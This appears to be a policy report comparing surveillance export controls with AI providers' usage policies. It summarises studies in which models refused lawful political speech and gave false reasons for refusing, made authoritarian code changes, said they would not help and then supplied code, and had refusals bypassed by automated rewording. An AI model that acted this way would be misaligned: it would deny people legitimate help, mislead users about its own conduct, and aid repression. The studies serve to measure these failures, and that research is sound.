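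The encryption precedent is weaker for AI, however, because PGP was a finished program, and nobody could get a copy back once it had left the country. By contrast, when the Commerce Department's order arrived in June 2026, Anthropic was able to disable Mythos and Fable for every user in the world. The episode also gives critics some support, because Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice and so had to cut off everyone. One customer with employees in Canada sued the government over the order.

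The precedent does apply to code that a model has already written, because the customer keeps it. So the futility argument is fairly strong against refusing to write short pieces of ordinary code, but much weaker against refusing to run continuing analysis on the provider's servers.

Delay also matters more for surveillance tools than it did for PGP. PGP protected the people who used it, and holding it back for a few months did little lasting good for the agencies that wanted to read their messages. A surveillance tool harms people who never chose it. A refusal that leaves a ministry without its contact map until after a protest may keep some of the organisers out of prison, even if the ministry eventually gets the software.

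## How states defined surveillance tools, and what the definitions caught

Encryption rules could set a threshold by key length, but no similar number separates spyware from the software used in penetration tests, which are attacks that a company orders on its own systems to find weak points. The Wassenaar states therefore had to describe surveillance technology in words when they agreed to control it in December 2013. Their description of network monitoring systems caused little trouble, but their description of spyware started a dispute that took the United States eight years to settle.

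Britain and France each proposed an addition to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list after critics attacked them for allowing sales of surveillance tools to authoritarian governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016). The resulting changes, listed in the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013), were one new entry for network surveillance, three for "intrusion software" and a definition of that term.

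### Five conditions for network surveillance

Entry 5A001.j covers systems that monitor internet traffic, but only if they meet all five conditions in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015):

- They analyse traffic at the application layer, where an email or a video call is recognisable as such, and they do so on a carrier-class network such as a national backbone.
- On that network, they extract selected content and metadata (for example, who sent a message and when).
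- They index what they extract.
- Their makers specially designed them to search by "hard selectors", meaning data tied to a person, such as a name, phone number or group affiliation.
- Their makers also specially designed them to map the relationships of a person or group.

Most ordinary products fail to meet at least one of these criteria. An internet provider's traffic management system may recognise video calls to speed them up, but it doesn't need to index them by the callers' names. A company's security software may search employees' email, but it runs on an office network. The entry also exempts systems specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network service. It therefore covers few products other than those built for police and intelligence agencies, so few companies had a reason to object. Korzak found that even in the United States, where the other new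 controls met fierce opposition, this one did not seem to be a problem.

The entry covers only systems that meet all five conditions, so a vendor can avoid it by leaving one out. For example, it does not cover a system that stores a country's traffic and searches it by name but does not map relationships. The marketing exemption depends on the designer's purpose rather than the buyer's, so a profiling system built for advertisers apparently stays exempt even when an interior ministry buys it.

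The entry does not cover the contact-mapping program that the ministry's contractor wanted. The program would meet the last two conditions, but it reads stored phone records rather than traffic on a backbone. The EU list also has a newer category, communication monitoring software, which Human Rights Watch describes as software that police use to analyse data from targeted interceptions. The category might cover the program if the phone records came from wiretaps, but it probably would not cover a version that ran on social media connections.

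### Intrusion software and the tools around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the two-part definition of intrusion software. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the device. Second, the software must either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

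None of the three entries controls intrusion software itself. Entry 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and 4D004 covers software for the same purposes. Entry 4E001.c covers the technology, meaning know-how, for developing intrusion software. With a typical spyware product, the operator's console and the server that infects the phones would need a licence, but the program that ends up on a journalist's phone would not. This was sensible in one respect, because it means a journalist who flies abroad with an infected phone is not exporting a controlled item.

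However, the definition depends on what code does to a device, regardless of who owns the device or whether they agreed. Modern phones and computers come with protective countermeasures, so a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) usually has to defeat them. An exploit that a bank commissions to test its own servers therefore meets the definition, just like one that secret police use against a dissident. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use to examine software, but not the exploits they write to test it.

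The know-how entry has the widest reach because security researchers share knowledge about exploits across borders as part of their normal work, whereas a company can choose not to sell a spyware console abroad.

### The American proposal and its repair

American agencies usually put Wassenaar changes into national rules within about six months. This time they took nearly three times as long, and on 20 May 2015 the Bureau published a proposal for comment instead of the usual final rule. The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for the US government's own use. Licensing officials would have refused applications by default for any item with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a device, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

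The Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls would cover penetration testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate vulnerability research and gave them until 20 July to reply.

Google, Cisco and Symantec opposed the rule. Companies feared it would be expensive and would slow the exchange of information about threats. Some of the civil society groups that had campaigned for controls on spyware also warned about its effect on research. Officials replied that they did not intend to restrict research or even the legal trade in zero-day flaws. That did little to reassure researchers, who had seen federal prosecutors stretch the wording of an older computer crime law to seek harsh sentences.

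It is unclear whether the fault lay with the Wassenaar wording or the Bureau's additions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that the proposal went beyond the 2013 text, particularly in its presumption of denial for zero-day items. EU countries had put the same entries into law without comparable opposition, which supports that view. But most of the world's cybersecurity companies were in the United States, so there were more people there to object. The US government eventually concluded that softening its own rule would not solve the problem.

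The United States dropped its proposed rule and went back to Wassenaar. On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States had proposed eliminating the controls on technology for developing intrusion software and would keep discussing the remaining controls on tools for commanding and delivering it. Most members had already written the 2013 entries into national law, so a major rewrite was unlikely. According to Korzak, the members agreed in 2016 and 2017 to exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cybersecurity incidents. The control on development technology remained, and it appears in the EU's 2024 guidelines.

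The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) brought the amended entries into American law. The Bureau issued this interim rule on 21 October 2021, took comments until 6 December, and postponed the effective date from 19 January 2022 to 7 March. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence, except in specified circumstances. However, according to DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each deal that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports.

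For about seven years, the EU applied the new controls and the United States did not, although some of the same products already needed American clearance because they contained encryption. Korzak attributes the difference partly to motive. European companies had been at the centre of the Arab Spring revelations, and European governments agreed that human rights should count in licensing but disagreed about how much. In the United States, the security industry's complaints outweighed human rights concerns for several years, and competition with China drove the later reforms. The delay hurt the people the controls were supposed to protect, and better wording in 2013 could have prevented much of it.

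### One bug report under three texts

Suppose an American researcher finds an unknown flaw in a German company's messaging app. She writes an exploit that escapes the phone's sandbox and makes the app run her instructions. She emails the company her code and an explanation of how it works so that the company can fix the flaw.

If the United States had copied the 2013 text verbatim, her exploit would have counted as intrusion software, which no entry controls by itself. But her explanation of how to escape the sandbox looks very much like technology for developing intrusion software, so she may have needed a licence to send it to the one company that could fix the flaw. She could have avoided the problem by publishing everything online, where criminals could also read it. The 2013 list does not control technology available to the general public, as cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled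 as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) points out.

The 2015 proposal would have resolved most of her doubt against her. The Bureau had said that it covered proprietary vulnerability research, and its exemption for Canada did not extend to Germany. It promised favourable review for "foreign commercial partners" in certain countries, but a partner needed a contract with the American company, and the German company may never have heard of her. She would have had to describe the item's functions in a letter and hand over source code if the Bureau asked for it. Because the flaw was a zero-day, officials might have started from a presumption of denial, while everyone who used the app remained exposed.

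Under the amended text, the exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers her email. If she sold the same explanation to a spyware company abroad, the exemption would not apply, but the know-how entry still would. Because the technical content is the same in both cases, a better technical description could not have distinguished them, and the negotiators solved the problem by exempting an activity instead.

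Some cases remain awkward, such as when the researcher sends the explanation to a curious friend at a foreign university, which does not obviously help anyone fix the flaw. But the exemption protects the exchange that matters most to everyone else's security, and it gives spyware vendors little room to exploit it.

### The EU's definition by design purpose

Another weakness of control lists is that they cover only technology somebody has already described. According to SIPRI, the only surveillance technology on the EU's list is specialised products for police and intelligence agencies. States left out truly dual-use technology because they feared disrupting the trade in legitimate security tools. Some specialised products are missing too, such as services that trick phone networks into revealing a subscriber's location. Switzerland has proposed adding these services to the Wassenaar list,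 but political divisions among the members make agreement unlikely soon. Germany and Spain have put data-retention systems, which store intercepted material for later use, on their national lists without waiting for the other members.

The EU's 2021 regulation tried to close such gaps with the catch-all control on unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It defines these items by what their designers meant them to do. Under the Council of the European Union's 2024 guidelines, a product counts as "specially designed" if its makers developed it mainly for covert surveillance, even if it can also do other things. Software for billing, marketing or network security is generally outside the definition. An item needs only one of the listed capabilities (monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data), so a vendor cannot avoid the control by leaving out a component, as it could with the network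 surveillance entry.

The guidelines give three examples of unlisted technology that may deserve attention: face and emotion recognition, location tracking devices and video surveillance systems. None is a clear case. Police use location trackers to collect evidence and advertisers use them to target customers, but a government could also use them for mass surveillance, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

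Surveillance is "covert" if people cannot objectively expect it, for instance because they do not know that a device is there and so cannot avoid it. SIPRI therefore doubts that the definition covers face recognition on street cameras that everyone can see, although this is among the most worrying uses. The Council's partial answer is that surveillance can count as covert even in a public place if the operator diverts the images to a purpose that people were not told about. But the operator makes that decision after buying the system, while "specially designed" refers to what the maker intended before selling it. An exporter could honestly report that it had designed a system to find lost children, even if the buyer then used it to search for protesters.

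When the European Commission published a draft of the guidelines in 2023, businesses asked for worked examples but did not get them. SIPRI found that use of the catch-all was limited as of October 2024, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it.

### Swedish phone-extraction tools

The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that bypass a phone's passcode and encryption and copy its messages, contacts, photos and location history. They can also copy login details for the owner's online accounts. According to Human Rights Watch, MSAB has exported such tools to India every year since 2023. Indian authorities have faced accusations since 2019 of using spyware against activists and journalists. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone in India had used MSAB's products in this way.

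The EU list has a separate category for forensic extraction tools, but the Swedish export authority told Human Rights Watch that MSAB's products may fall under an exception. It pointed to the guidelines, under which a tool that is not specially designed for covert surveillance is not a cyber-surveillance item. Sweden reported to the Commission that in 2023 it received no applications to export cyber-surveillance items and authorised no such exports.

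The Swedish interpretation is a reasonable reading of the words, because police normally use these tools on a phone they have seized, and its owner knows they have it. But secrecy is only one of the things that make surveillance dangerous. A detained journalist who watches an officer plug in her phone is no better off than one whose phone the police hacked remotely, and her sources are in the same danger.

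The case also shows a flaw in the catch-all, which the EU wrote to address abusive surveillance. Despite its name, it applies only to cyber-surveillance items, so a product must pass the design test before the buyer's intentions matter. If MSAB's tools are not cyber-surveillance items, the catch-all would not apply to them even if the company knew that a buyer planned to use them on political prisoners. Other laws might still stop such a sale.

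The regulation schedules a general evaluation from September 2026, and the Commission told Human Rights Watch that it would start as early as May. The evaluation could close this gap fairly easily by extending the catch-all to tools that defeat a device's security, whether or not the owner knows. Human Rights Watch has asked for other changes, including a requirement that exporters of listed items notify the authorities when their own checks find a risk of misuse. Exporters of unlisted items must already do so when they are aware of such a risk. SIPRI suggests that the Commission, the European Parliament, member states and campaigners develop real or fictional case studies together. These would cost little and would help exporters more than another abstract definition.

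### How the three kinds of test fail

The 2013 entries depend on a product's technical features, and the EU definition depends on what it was designed to do. A rule could also depend only on the harm that the buyer is likely to do with the product. The EU uses this test too, but only for products that already meet its design test. The table shows how each test, used alone, would probably treat five exports.

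| Export | Technical features | Design purpose | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit details for the software's maker | Covered in 2013, exempt after the amendments | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phone-extraction tool for police who jail journalists | Possibly exempt | Not covered, on the Swedish reading | Covered if the seller knows |
| Face recognition for visible street cameras | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered if the seller knows |
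| Program that maps protesters' contacts from social media | Not covered | Covered if the specification shows the purpose | Covered if the seller knows |
| Office database that a ministry later fills with files on critics | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, because nobody knows yet |

A technical test is the easiest to apply consistently, since two engineers examining the same product should usually agree. It works well when only dangerous products have the features it tests for, as with systems that index traffic on a national internet backbone by name. It works badly for exploits, because attackers and defenders need the same features. It also misses any new product until the members of a slow-moving organisation agree to add it.

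A design test works better for new products, but it depends on what the maker says it intended. A vendor can describe a surveillance system as a public safety platform and remove the word "covert" from its brochure. The test also works poorly for general-purpose tools, which can do great harm even though nobody designed them to.

The harm test comes closest to what campaigners care about, and it is the only one of the three that would treat the same extraction tool differently depending on which police force has it. But it depends on knowledge that sellers may not have and have little commercial reason to look for. The test covers very little if sellers must know that harm will result, and nearly everything, including the office database, if harm need only be possible.

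AI providers face the same choice when they write a refusal policy, but they have an advantage over export officials. An export official has to infer the designers' intent from a finished product, whereas a model that writes software is used while the product is being designed. If a contractor asks for a program that ranks protest organisers by how many people they know, the purpose is clear from the request. A design test therefore works better for requests to build things than for exports, although it still fails if the contractor disguises the purpose.

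A rule against helping with any code that defeats a phone's protections would repeat the American mistake of 2013, because the model would have to refuse the researcher with the bug report. A better rule would exempt recognisable defensive activities, such as reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. The model often cannot verify that the user will send the report there. But the German company does not need a finished tool for breaking into other people's phones, so the model can help her describe the flaw and write the email without turning her exploit into one.

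## What AI companies forbid and what their models refuse

AI companies have had to write their own definitions of forbidden surveillance, and these rely much less on a product's technical features than the Wassenaar definitions did. Most clauses depend on what the user does with the model, whether the people affected have consented, or what the user hopes to achieve, and the model often has to guess at consent and purpose.

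### The surveillance clauses

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its usage policy forbids tracking people's location, biometrics, online activities, communications or associations without their consent, whether live or from data already collected. Its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. The policy also forbids customers to "build, improve, or enhance" the surveillance capabilities of systems designed for such uses, so a contractor who speeds up a ministry's tracking database breaks the rules even if he never looks anyone up in it.

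These clauses cover the contact-mapping program because it analyses people's associations from stored records, although most of the export definitions did not cover it. They also cover the police unit with a warrant for two suspects, since the policy makes no exception for warrants. Police may use Claude for legal research, but not to monitor suspects or suggest whom to arrest. Unless a government has negotiated its own contract, the written rule is close to the fixed refusal that campaigners want from spyware vendors.

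The policy exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account or an app they have opted into. It also exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, legal research by police and courts, and journalism, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". Read literally, this condition removes much of the exemption for journalism. A reporter who follows a minister's private jet through public flight data is tracking the minister's property without consent, which the section prohibits. Anthropic presumably has in mind purposes such as intimidation, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

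OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They specifically ban some uses, including face recognition databases without consent, live biometric identification in public places, social scoring, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. OpenAI could therefore approve the police unit after reviewing it, so its rule is closer to licensing by end user.

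Several of these bans follow the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the Act's prohibited practices for customers, and Anthropic uses almost the same words as the Act when it bans inferring race, political opinions or trade union membership from biometric data. Borrowing from a statute gives a company definitions that lawyers already know, but the company can also end up adopting the statute's limits. OpenAI's clause on biometric identification covers only real-time identification, so it would not by itself forbid matching faces in recorded footage of last week's protest, though the general rule on profiling probably would.

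Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) is much shorter. It prohibits content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and using biometrics without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The ban and the exceptions are so broad that an outsider could not predict how Google would answer the reporter or the police unit.

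Developers of open-weight models restrict less. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without the rights and consents "required by applicable laws", which restricts police little in a country whose law lets them collect whatever they want. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the Chinese company's Kimi K2 model, lets anyone use the model "without restriction". Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the one added duty is to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. An interior ministry could therefore run K2 on its own computers without agreeing to any limits on surveillance.

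The table sorts the main surveillance clauses of the three companies that run their own hosted models by what each clause depends on.

| Depends on | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Improving systems designed for prohibited surveillance | Face recognition databases without consent | Malware |
| The act | Suggesting whom to investigate or arrest | Live biometric identification in public; social scoring | Unsupervised automated decisions that harm people's rights |
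| The target's consent | Tracking location, communications or associations | Monitoring or profiling people from private information | Any tracking or monitoring |
| The user's purpose | Unmasking people or compiling dossiers in order to harass or surveil them | Police, intelligence or national security work without approval | None on surveillance |

All three use consent as a test, which covers some cases that export law misses. The Swedish phone-extraction tools may fall outside the EU definition because the owner knows the police have her phone, but a consent clause still applies because she has not agreed to the search. However, police rarely ask suspects for consent, so the test cannot distinguish a lawful investigation from persecution.

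Anthropic's main usage policy requires consent for monitoring people, but its guidance for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may be looser. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives monitoring people "without notification or consent" as an example of a prohibited use, which seems to let an employer monitor staff after only telling them.

### Defining an influence operation

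A definition of spyware can describe what code does to a phone, but the output of an influence operation may be ordinary political speech. A farmer who posts "The new water charges will ruin small farms" under her own name is expressing a legitimate opinion. If a government agency posts the same sentence from the accounts of two hundred invented farmers, it becomes part of an influence operation. A model asked to draft the sentence may have no information that distinguishes the two cases.

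Providers define covert influence operations by what the people behind them hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) counts hidden intentions as well as hidden identities. Anthropic's current policy forbids fake personas that mislead people about who is speaking or how widely others share a view, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway the public or officials, and networks of websites or accounts that falsely appear independent of each other. It also forbids planting content with a disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will draw on it for answers.

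As with surveillance, Anthropic bans both building the infrastructure and running the campaign. It also bans selling such services. Google prohibits impersonation and false claims that a human alone created content, if the user intends to deceive. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers disinformation, impersonation and fake engagement.

Until September 2025, Anthropic prohibited all lobbying and campaign content. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users said this also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September, the rule covered only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns. The election section of the current policy does not mention voter targeting by name.

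The 2013 controls on intrusion software also covered legitimate work until the rule-makers narrowed them. Anthropic could make its change alone with a month's notice, while the Wassenaar states needed consensus and took four years to settle their exemptions.

OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT for internal memos, data analysis, slogans and speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to mass-produce campaign emails or posts, decide which voter should receive which message, or run a public chatbot, even if everything they send is honest. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

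A rule about scale is easier to enforce than a rule about deception. OpenAI can see in its logs that a customer has requested three thousand versions of an email, but it cannot see who is paying for them. However, OpenAI gives no number for "scaled", so the limit is much vaguer than the key lengths in the encryption rules. The rule may also hinder an honest local campaign more than a foreign intelligence service, which can spread its requests over many accounts.

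OpenAI's page lists worked examples of both permitted and prohibited uses. Exporters asked the European Commission for such a list and did not get one. Anthropic's examples for agents cover only prohibited uses.

### How models responded to authoritarian requests

Policies do not show what the models do. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes a test of whether leading models help with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of a company's critics. In March 2026, Hall ran 138 scenarios on five models, at six levels of difficulty, and used other language models to score the answers.

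Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 helped with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 helped with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine programming work on software whose authoritarian purpose was fairly obvious from the existing code but not visible anywhere else. All five models did the work almost every time.

The last result is directly relevant to Anthropic's clause about improving surveillance systems, because most programmers contribute to such systems through routine maintenance. Claude did refuse in one case to improve code for identifying dissidents. In another, it warned the user about the code but made the change anyway.

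In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues built on Hall's work in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They adapted 96 requests, twelve in each of eight categories: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, the surveillance state, suppression of the opposition, personality cults, democratic erosion and ethnic persecution. They translated the requests into Chinese and French and tested ten models. They report refusal rates by model, not by category, so the rates do not show whether models refuse surveillance requests more often than requests to rig an election.

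For their main comparison, they matched 58 of the political requests with similarly harmful requests on other subjects, such as hacking and harassment. On a separate set of 144 political requests, they used a program to reword each refused request up to 64 times to see whether the model still refused. The table gives the English-language results for the eight large commercial models.

| Model | Refused political requests | Refused other harmful requests | Political refusals overcome by rewording |
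|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 98% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21% | 84% | 16% |
| Doubao | 97% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 88% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 100% | 74% |

Every model refused the political requests less often than the other harmful ones, but the gap was small for Doubao and very large for Gemini. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found a similar difference between models on a different task. GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions such as support for terrorism, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade.

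The last column matters as much as the first, because a provider that published only its refusal rate would leave out how often those refusals could be bypassed. GPT-5.5 and Claude refused nearly the same share of direct requests, but the program eventually got past almost two thirds of GPT-5.5's refusals and only about one in twelve of Claude's.

These numbers need some caution because Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers to label refusals, switched off the models' reasoning modes, and call their rewording results preliminary. Human coders did agree closely with the AI reviewers on a sample of 480 answers. Hall found that a DeepSeek model helped with nearly 80% of direct requests, while Liu and colleagues found that one refused 79%. The two tests used different requests and scoring, and possibly different versions of the model, so neither figure shows how DeepSeek models behave in general.

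### ChatGPT and surveillance requests

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) covers surveillance in more depth. It reports on 110 requests made to ChatGPT's public website, without logging in, between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 that used techniques known to get around refusals (73%). The table combines both kinds.

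| Category | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several methods | 12 | 92% |
| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 65% |
| Automated monitoring workflows | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

Disinformation produced the most refusals, even though it is the hardest category to define. The deception is obvious in a request to invent news stories, but a request to plan a camera network looks like an engineering task. Hussain suggests that ChatGPT also failed to recognise how harmless-looking capabilities become more dangerous in combination, which would explain the top row.

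In three cases ChatGPT said it would not help, then supplied code for a narrower version of the task. Two automated classifiers that other researchers use to score harmful answers did not flag these responses, so a provider that relied on such tools would have missed them.

The percentages describe only this set of requests, not surveillance requests in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, and some have legitimate uses, such as one for a face recognition system covering many cameras. One person labelled the answers, although two language models agreed with those labels 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. OpenAI does not disclose which model its public site runs, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The test also took place before OpenAI's current policy came into force.

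### Refusing the wrong people

Models also refuse to help people who are criticising or resisting repressive governments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, measured this in July in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about governments that allow free speech and 34% of requests about governments that restrict it. The Board sent the requests from Australia, so the restrictive governments' laws did not apply to the user.

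The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable too. Some models refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such policy existed. The Board used a small number of prompts and could not determine what caused the difference.

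Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on the same problem. They wrote lawful, peaceful requests from an ordinary citizen, such as for help organising a petition or writing an opinion piece, and changed only the cities and the government. The four large models from Chinese developers refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of the otherwise identical requests about other countries. The four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

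Nearly all the American refusals were of requests for help with organising other people rather than expressing an opinion. Some may reflect concern for the user, since organising a sit-in in Beijing is a serious risk. But a model could explain the risk and still help, and an adult who wants to petition her government has probably already thought about the risk.

Two other studies had similar findings. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) found substantially higher refusal rates in Chinese models than in models from elsewhere. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) took prompts based on censored material, removed everything except the topic, and asked seven older models whether they could answer questions about it. Most of the models refused some topics, which is hard to justify on safety grounds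 because the question contained nothing harmful.

The problem extends beyond political speech. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. It contrasts this with Hall's finding that models tend to carry out authoritarian instructions. The contrast fits Hall's results for programming work but is slightly oversimplified, since Claude and GPT resisted all of his direct requests.

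There is less evidence about requests from journalists and human rights investigators. The Oversight Board and Liu and colleagues tested flyers, poems, petitions and opinion pieces, but not requests from a reporter trying to identify the officers in a video of a beating or a rights group tracing the owners of a spyware company. Such requests look much more like surveillance than a request for a protest flyer does, so models may well refuse them more often.

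### Why behaviour departs from the written rules

This is partly because the rules depend on consent, sponsorship and purpose, which rarely appear in a conversation, so a model has to rely on what a request resembles. A request for a flyer attacking a king looks harmful, while one for a camera network looks like ordinary engineering. The 2013 definition of intrusion software had a similar weakness, because it left out whether the device's owner had consented.

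But better recognition would not solve everything. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the political requests instead of carrying them out, three of the models correctly labelled political criticism as involving no organising 95% of the time. Yet those three refused about a fifth of the requests they had labelled that way. Claude made the opposite error in Hall's test, where it warned about the code but did the work anyway. In both cases the models could draw the distinction but did not act on it, which suggests that some of the fault lies in training.

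Exemptions are also less reliable in a model than in a statute. The Wassenaar states fixed much of their problem by exempting vulnerability disclosure, and researchers could read the exemption and rely on it. A reporter can't rely on Anthropic's exemption for journalism in the same way, because the model may still refuse her request. Anthropic warns that a blocked answer does not necessarily mean the user has broken its policy.

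Errors in a model's refusals are also harder for outsiders to find and correct. In 2015, security companies had two months to read the American proposal and object before it took effect. But as Liu and colleagues point out, only the user who receives a refusal sees it. If a newspaper finds out that a model helped a secret police force, the company learns about it quickly. The company may never learn about the campaigner who gave up on her flyer, so it has more reason to correct harmful assistance than mistaken refusals.

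## Whether licensing authorities and vendors knew their customers

Exporters and licensing officials have had company registers, signed statements, embassy reports and years of news coverage about the buyer, which is far more information than the text of a conversation provides. They still supplied governments that spied on their critics. In some cases somebody lied to them, but several of the worst sales went ahead when the relevant facts were already public.

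### What an exporter has to know

American export rules define "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the old wording survived. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, quotes the old wording as current law and dates it to 1996.

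The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives companies guidance on acting under this standard, starting with a search for "red flags". An exporter can normally rely on what the customer says, but a red flag obliges it to ask more about the end use, the end user and the destination. The exporter must settle its suspicions before shipping, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. It also may not protect itself by cutting off information it would normally receive.

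The EU's catch-all control sets an easier test, since exporters must notify only when they have positive knowledge. The Council of the European Union adds that a theoretical risk, meaning one not based on the facts of the particular sale, is not enough. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, called this a possible loophole in its comments on the draft guidelines. It said that an exporter selling to China, where the government's mass surveillance is well documented, could accept an official's assurance that the use was legitimate and then treat the risk of abuse as theoretical. The final guidelines kept the wording.

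Germany's export control office, BAFA, takes a stricter view of ignorance in its *Merkblatt zum Art. 5 der neuen EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung*, a leaflet for exporters. BAFA agrees that exporters have no duty to notify if they merely think abuse possible or are carelessly unaware of it. But it considers them aware if they know of sources that would supply the information without special effort or, depending on the circumstances, if they deliberately ignore obvious evidence. A company that does no checks cannot use its ignorance as a defence ("Passivität schützt nicht", or "passivity does not protect"). The leaflet is not legally binding, and a court could disagree with it.

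BAFA also considers cases where knowledge is spread across a company. In its example, the developers know that their product can covertly monitor people, while the sales team discovers that the customer has used similar products to monitor the opposition illegally. BAFA wants one office to bring this information together and notify the authority. An AI provider could have the same problem if its sales staff negotiated with a ministry while a separate team investigated misuse by that ministry's contractors.

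Some EU countries have lowered the threshold in national law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists nine that require a licence once the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" an abusive use: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Two of Belgium's three regions do the same, but Germany, France, Greece, Spain and Poland do not.

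The wording could decide whether an ordinary sale needs a licence. For example, an interior ministry might want to buy an unlisted system for covertly tracking phones, saying it will help to find kidnap victims. During a demonstration, one of its officers asks whether the system can list everyone who attended a particular rally. That question would give a company in Denmark or Italy grounds for suspicion, so it would need a licence. A company in a country without the lower threshold could argue that one question does not amount to positive knowledge, although BAFA would expect a German company to find out why the officer had asked.

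The American catch-all controls that CSET describes cover missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not internal repression, so the strict American test of knowledge, which would be the most useful standard here, does not apply. The EU's controls do cover repression, but they make it easier for exporters to say that they did not know. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Bureau to restrict Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service", which could close part of the gap in the American controls.

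### The warning signs

The Council's guidelines list red flags for exporters. Some concern the product, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance or reports of a similar item being misused for repression. Others concern the buyer, such as an obvious relationship with a foreign government that has a record of serious abuses. BAFA adds checks on the destination, including whether its laws restrict privacy unreasonably and whether journalists or opposition members face persecution there.

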